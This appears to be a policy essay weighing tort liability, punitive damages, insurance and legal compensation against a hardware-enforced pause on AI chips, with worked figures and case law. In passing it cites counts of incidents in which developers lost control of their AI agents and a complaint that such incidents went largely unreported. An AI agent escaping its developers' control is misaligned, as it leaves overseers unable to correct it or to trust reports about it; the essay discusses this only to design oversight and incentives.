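Courts can raise damages to make up for victims who don't sue. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if victims sue half the time, doubling the award restores a company's full incentive to take care. But higher damages don't help when the company can't pay them.

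Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors whether or not one happens.

### How liability lets a regulator ask for less

Shavell treats liability and regulation as tools that can be used together. In a numerical example from his model, many people do something risky, and an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on who has it. Each person knows their own figure, but the regulator knows only the range. Someone who spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−0.1x), so every extra $10 removes almost two-thirds of the remaining risk.

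A regulator working alone has to set one minimum for everybody. The best choice is $86.12, which is right for someone who would cause the average harm of $55,000, but too strict for safer people and too lax for more dangerous ones. The table shows what changes when victims can also sue.

| Each person's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best minimum alongside liability | Whom the minimum affects |
|---|---|---|---|
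| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those who would cause less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | Everybody |

In the top row, the more dangerous people already spend over $70 because they fear being sued, so the regulator can relax the rule for everyone else. In the bottom row, that fear is too weak for liability to add anything to the rule. An AI catastrophe is a far more extreme case than the bottom row.

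Shavell's model also suggests a problem with Buterin's version of a pause, because a uniform rule works best when the people it covers pose similar risks. Two companies training frontier models might pose similar risks, but a frontier training cluster poses very different risks from a hospital's diagnostic software. By Shavell's reasoning, a pause on large training runs would therefore be better than one on every industrial chip. However, Buterin wants uniformity to stop governments from exempting their friends, and the model does not account for favouritism.

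### Liability first, a pause if it fails

Buterin would try liability first and keep a pause as a fallback. That order works for deciding when to pause, but the chips needed to enforce a pause would have to be introduced well beforehand. Permission-checking chips would take an estimated five and a half to eight years to become widespread, so governments that waited for liability to fail before ordering them would be unable to use them to enforce a pause during that time.

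Even the decision to press it needs evidence that liability has failed, and a quiet period is very weak evidence either way. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% a month if liability isn't working and 0.1% a month if it is. The chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is:

0.99¹² ≈ 89% if liability isn't working

0.999¹² ≈ 99% if it is

A government that saw a quiet year would have learned almost nothing about which world it was in.

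Court judgments would be better evidence of whether liability was working, but they take years, and companies' behaviour would be a quicker guide. If developers expect to pay for accidents, they should spend more on monitoring, postpone their riskiest tests and lose control of their agents less often for a given amount of testing. With about 80 such incidents a year, chance alone would usually move the count by about nine, so a fall to 40 would be easy to distinguish from chance. Legislators could state in advance what fall they expected and how long they would wait for it. They would also have to make reporting compulsory and define an incident strictly, or companies would improve the figures by changing the definition.

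Weil's punitive damages are meant to impose liability for a catastrophe before it happens. Shavell points out that ordinary liability has an advantage over a tax on risky behaviour because the court sets the amount after the harm, when it can see how large the harm was. Weil's plan loses that advantage, since a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A government would need the same estimate to decide on a pause. If nobody can make it, both the court and the government will struggle to decide.

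### Caps, strict liability and safe harbours together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would combine liability with limits on compute. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets out four measures: compute reporting, compute caps, stricter liability, and licences for powerful systems.

| | Total compute (FLOP) | Running speed (FLOP a second) |
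|---|---|---|
| Developers must report above | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Governments forbid above, at first | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |

The speed limits apply while a system is producing answers. Aguirre says 10¹⁸ FLOP a second takes about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. He seems to count the B200s at a lower precision, which makes them look faster relative to the H100s, so the counting standard he asks for would matter a great deal.

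When he wrote, no developer had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP. The cluster of 100,000 Rubin GPUs from the earlier examples would now reach that cap in about 13 days. GPT-6 Astra may have exceeded it. If OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 Blackwell Ultra chips for five months, it used about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With H100s instead, the total would have stayed below the cap.

Below the caps, liability would depend on a system's capability, generality, and autonomy. Developers and hosts of a system with all three would face strict liability, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole award from any responsible party, and the parties would then divide the cost among themselves. If the shipping company in the hospital example could pay only $200,000 of the $5 million, the developer would owe the rest.

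A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by proving that its system lacked one of the three properties or was reliably controllable. A capable, general system that only answers questions would qualify, as would a self-driving car. Aguirre hopes that companies will choose these safer designs to avoid the liability. The exemption is weakest on autonomy, because a customer can make a passive model autonomous with a short program that feeds the model's answers back to it and acts on them. Aguirre partly anticipates this by telling assessors to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can.

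He also wants judges to have a clear way to halt training or inference that endangers the public. But he doesn't expect liability to prevent a large-scale disaster. He values it mainly because it could start at once, while the EU's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed.

American legislators have drafted similar combinations. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, so how much victims gained would depend on whether they could sue under the new duty. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations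 are lawmakers pushing?*). Unlike Buterin's pause, both bills would let officials stop one company while its competitors carried on.

A proposal published in Lawfare would extend joint liability to competitors. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible company could pay, the other frontier companies would cover the rest, as insurers in an American state contribute when one of them fails. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others. A company might also support a pause, because a rival's reckless training run could bankrupt it.

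### Penalties for evading a pause

Liability rules can also help enforce a pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues would back up their Compute Pause Button by having regulators seize illicit chips and fine the data centres that ran them.

How large would a fine have to be? Suppose an owner secretly runs 5,000 B200s for a year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price at $9.52 an hour in late November, so the computing would be worth:

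5,000 × 8,760 hours × $9.52 ≈ $417 million

If inspectors catch a quarter of such owners, which is Epoch AI's guess for chip smuggling, the fine has to exceed four times that, or about $1.7 billion. Even this is too low, because a pause that removed most legal computing would make the rest worth far more than today's rent, and a company that secretly trained the leading model would gain still more.

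Many companies could not pay such a fine, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for that problem. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies heavily on criminal liability. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that people who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that companies could lose their federal charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and that the House and Senate versions of the bill were still in committee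 in November.

Strict liability suits unlicensed chips better than it suits AI in general. A court would only have to decide whether a developer's chips ran without permission and whether that caused the harm, not how careful the developer had been. Penalties for tampering need more care, because a technician could break a seal while replacing a fan. Legislators might impose a fine for any broken seal and reserve prison for people who meant to unlock the chip.

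A faulty lock might let chips run during a pause or stop them when nobody had ordered one. Manufacturers would need to be liable for both failures. If they were liable only for chips that escaped a pause, they would design locks that stopped chips at the slightest doubt, and hospitals would suffer from the false alarms.

Deliberate faults would deserve much harsher treatment. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests, and in 2017 it agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty in the United States. A chipmaker could build a lock that worked only during inspections. But a manufacturer that built a lock to the government's exact design would argue that the government should be responsible for any flaws. American courts have accepted a version of that defence for military equipment since 1988.

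### What idle chips would cost

A pause could be a mistake, or could last long after the danger had passed. Either way, somebody would own chips that earned nothing. For 100,000 chips over a year, the loss is 876 million chip-hours:

| Chip and type of price | Price per hour | Value of 876 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Older round figure | $2.00 | $1.75 billion |
| H100, actual rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $2.4 billion |
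| H100, advertised, October 2026 | $3.53 | $3.1 billion |
| B200, implied, November 2026 | $9.52 | $8.3 billion |
| B300, implied, November 2026 | $10.85 | $9.5 billion |

The October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Owners of idle chips would save little on electricity, since 100,000 H100s use about $70 million worth a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

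Prices also change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that B200 rents had risen 120% since January. A law that fixed compensation at January's price would have paid less than half the market rate.

At $2.74 an hour, the world's 53 million H100-equivalents would earn about $1.3 trillion a year if owners rented out all of them. A 90% cut would remove about $1.1 trillion of that, or $22 billion a week, not counting any harm to the hospitals and businesses that rely on the chips. These figures are rough, since most owners use their chips themselves and a pause would change the rental price. Counting only money, losing $1.1 trillion to avoid a $10 trillion catastrophe is worthwhile only if the pause lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 11 percentage points. A pause on training alone would cost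 much less, so a much smaller reduction in risk could justify it.

No levy could cover such losses. A 1% levy on the rental value of every chip would raise about $13 billion a year, enough to replace four days of lost income. That money could support hospitals and small cloud companies but not the whole industry.

### Should the people who refuse to sign be immune?

There is a strong argument for giving the three signatories in Buterin's scheme immunity. If they could be sued for wrongly stopping the chips but not for wrongly letting them run, they would always sign, because no official would risk a $22 billion claim to stop the chips for a week.

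In many countries, the officials running a pause would already have legal immunity. American law bars damages claims over officials' policy judgements, even bad ones, and the United Nations is immune from suit in national courts. Such immunity can leave victims without compensation. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, thousands of people died, and American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit.

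A reasonable compromise would shield the holders from liability for honest decisions, but not for taking bribes or trading on advance knowledge of a pause. Owners could receive a fixed payment for each day of a pause, whether or not it turned out to be justified. If they were paid only when a pause was a mistake, an institution that had made one would have a reason to prolong the pause rather than admit the mistake. Payments that rose with time would give governments a reason to end a pause promptly, but might also lead them to end a necessary one too soon.

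### When the US government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If officials took over a data centre and used its chips for defence, the government would almost certainly have to pay. The Supreme Court required payment in 1949 for a laundry that the Army had run during the Second World War.

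The government might not have to compensate owners for an order to leave chips idle. In 1942 it closed most American gold mines so that miners and equipment would go to more useful work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines. In 2002 the Court also declined to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking that required compensation. In such cases judges weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action.

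These cases suggest that a soft pause of one or two years might well be upheld without compensation, but chips have much shorter useful lives than land or gold mines. Land around a lake is still there after 32 months, while accountants commonly give a GPU a useful life of six years, so a two-year pause would use up a third of it and a ten-year pause would outlast it. Owners' expectations also matter, so somebody who buys a chip with a well-publicised lock has a weaker claim than somebody whose existing chip acquires one through a firmware update. Owners would have their strongest claim if the government made them hand over their GPUs, because the Court held in 2015 that the government must pay for taking a farmer's raisins just as it must for taking his land.

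### What the contracts say

Contracts determine who bears any losses from a pause that the government doesn't cover. Cloud agreements usually contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a company from delivering when an event beyond its control prevents it. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, has long included government orders among these events. A customer cut off by a pause would probably get no damages, but would not normally have to pay for computing it didn't receive.

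The cloud company would then have no income and would still owe its lenders. Asianet Newsable describes many specialist cloud companies as debt-heavy, and reports that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres. At an assumed interest rate of 8%, that debt would cost $3.2 billion a year whether or not the chips ran.

Under Buterin's mechanism, chips would stop because an international body had not sent a signed message, and it is unclear whether that would count as a government order under these clauses. A court might also find that a cloud company that bought chips with a lock knew the risk and should have planned for it. New contracts could settle this in a sentence by naming a missing signature as an excuse for non-performance and specifying who keeps any prepayment.

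A company that paused voluntarily would be in a weaker position than one ordered to pause, because the pause would be within its control. Holland & Knight lists private lawsuits, the allocation of liability and directors' duties to shareholders among the risks of an agreement to slow down. A government order would remove much of that risk, along with the antitrust problem.

### Should obeying the rules be a defence?

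It would be dangerous to protect developers from lawsuits over harm their models caused in the meantime because they had obeyed every pause, though a developer might argue for this. In Shavell's model, the regulator could lower the minimum to $70 only because fear of lawsuits made the riskier people spend more than that on precautions. In the example with $80,000 of assets, the most dangerous people spend about $89. If meeting the minimum protected them from lawsuits, they would spend $70, and their accidents would become more than six times as likely.

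Shavell notes that complying with regulations does not generally protect a company from liability. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits over its design, though a year later it refused similar protection for drug labels. Aguirre would eventually make compliance with AI regulation a safe harbour. Such protection is easier to defend for his strictest tier, where a developer would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety before building anything, than for a rule that only limits compute.

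Compliance with a pause is weak evidence that a developer took care. A signature is valid as long as nobody has ordered a pause, even if nobody has examined the model running on the chip. A developer should therefore get no credit in court merely because its chips had permission to run.

A developer deserves protection from liability for harm that the pause order made unavoidable. If a patient suffers because a hospital's software stopped during a pause, the developer shouldn't be liable, because it could not lawfully have kept the software running. If a pause on training prevents a developer from correcting a flaw, a court shouldn't blame it for failing to retrain the model. But the developer could still warn customers, add a filter or withdraw the model, and could fairly be held liable if it did none of these.

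### Insurance prices as an early warning

In theory, an insurer's premium is a public estimate of risk. Shavell shows that if an insurer can observe how careful a customer is, it will charge the expected cost of that customer's accidents. Governments might then notice a growing risk from a sudden rise in premiums, before an accident happened.

But the premium on an ordinary policy would barely rise as the danger of catastrophe grew, because insurers limit what they pay. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and ordinary accidents cost the insurer an average of $10 million a year. A 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year adds only $100,000. If that chance rose tenfold, the fair premium would rise about 9%, from $10.1 million to $11 million. Insurers often raise prices by more than that for unrelated reasons.

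Investors could trade the risk of catastrophe separately through bonds that lose their value if a defined disaster occurs, as they already do for hurricanes. A tenfold increase in the danger would then be much easier to see in the bonds' prices. Those prices would still leave out the worst outcomes, because nobody buys protection that would pay out after the financial system had collapsed. Insurers also need to know what the companies are doing. If they don't, Shavell expects them to sell only partial cover, and its price would reflect their ignorance as much as the danger. A jump in premiums could therefore be a good reason to inspect the companies, but not to shut down AI chips worldwide.

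### How each could weaken the other

Shavell assumes in his model that liability and regulation interfere with each other only through the amount of care people take. With a pause, they might interfere badly in other ways.

A pause depends on warnings, and liability gives companies a reason to hide them. If California's complaint is right, OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. Suppose three serious incidents come before a catastrophe, and governments have a one in three chance of hearing about each. They would have a 70% chance of hearing about at least one. If fear of huge damages reduced the chance for each incident to one in ten, their chance of hearing about at least one would fall to 27%.

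Companies could also prevent the warnings without hiding anything, by eliminating small accidents in ways that don't make a catastrophe less likely. The limit on punitive damages in Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* would reduce the incentive to do this, but it would not replace the evidence that those accidents would have provided.

A pause would in turn weaken liability by taking away the money developers would need to pay damages. A company that had lost a year's revenue and still had to pay its lenders might go bankrupt, and people it had injured earlier would usually be paid only after lenders whose loans were secured on its chips. Developers might also take more risks if they trusted governments to impose a pause in time, while officials might delay one because they trusted the courts. In Congress, the industry could accept a power to pause in exchange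 for protection from lawsuits. Victims would then lose their claims immediately, even if the government never used the power.

Some of these problems can be fixed. In the United States, pilots who promptly report a safety problem to a confidential NASA system can avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, and courts cannot use official accident investigators' conclusions as evidence in damages claims. AI developers could get similar protection for incidents they report within days, and face much larger penalties for incidents they conceal. Victims could still sue over the harm itself. To keep money available for them during a pause, regulators could require each developer to put part of its revenue in a trust that lenders cannot claim.
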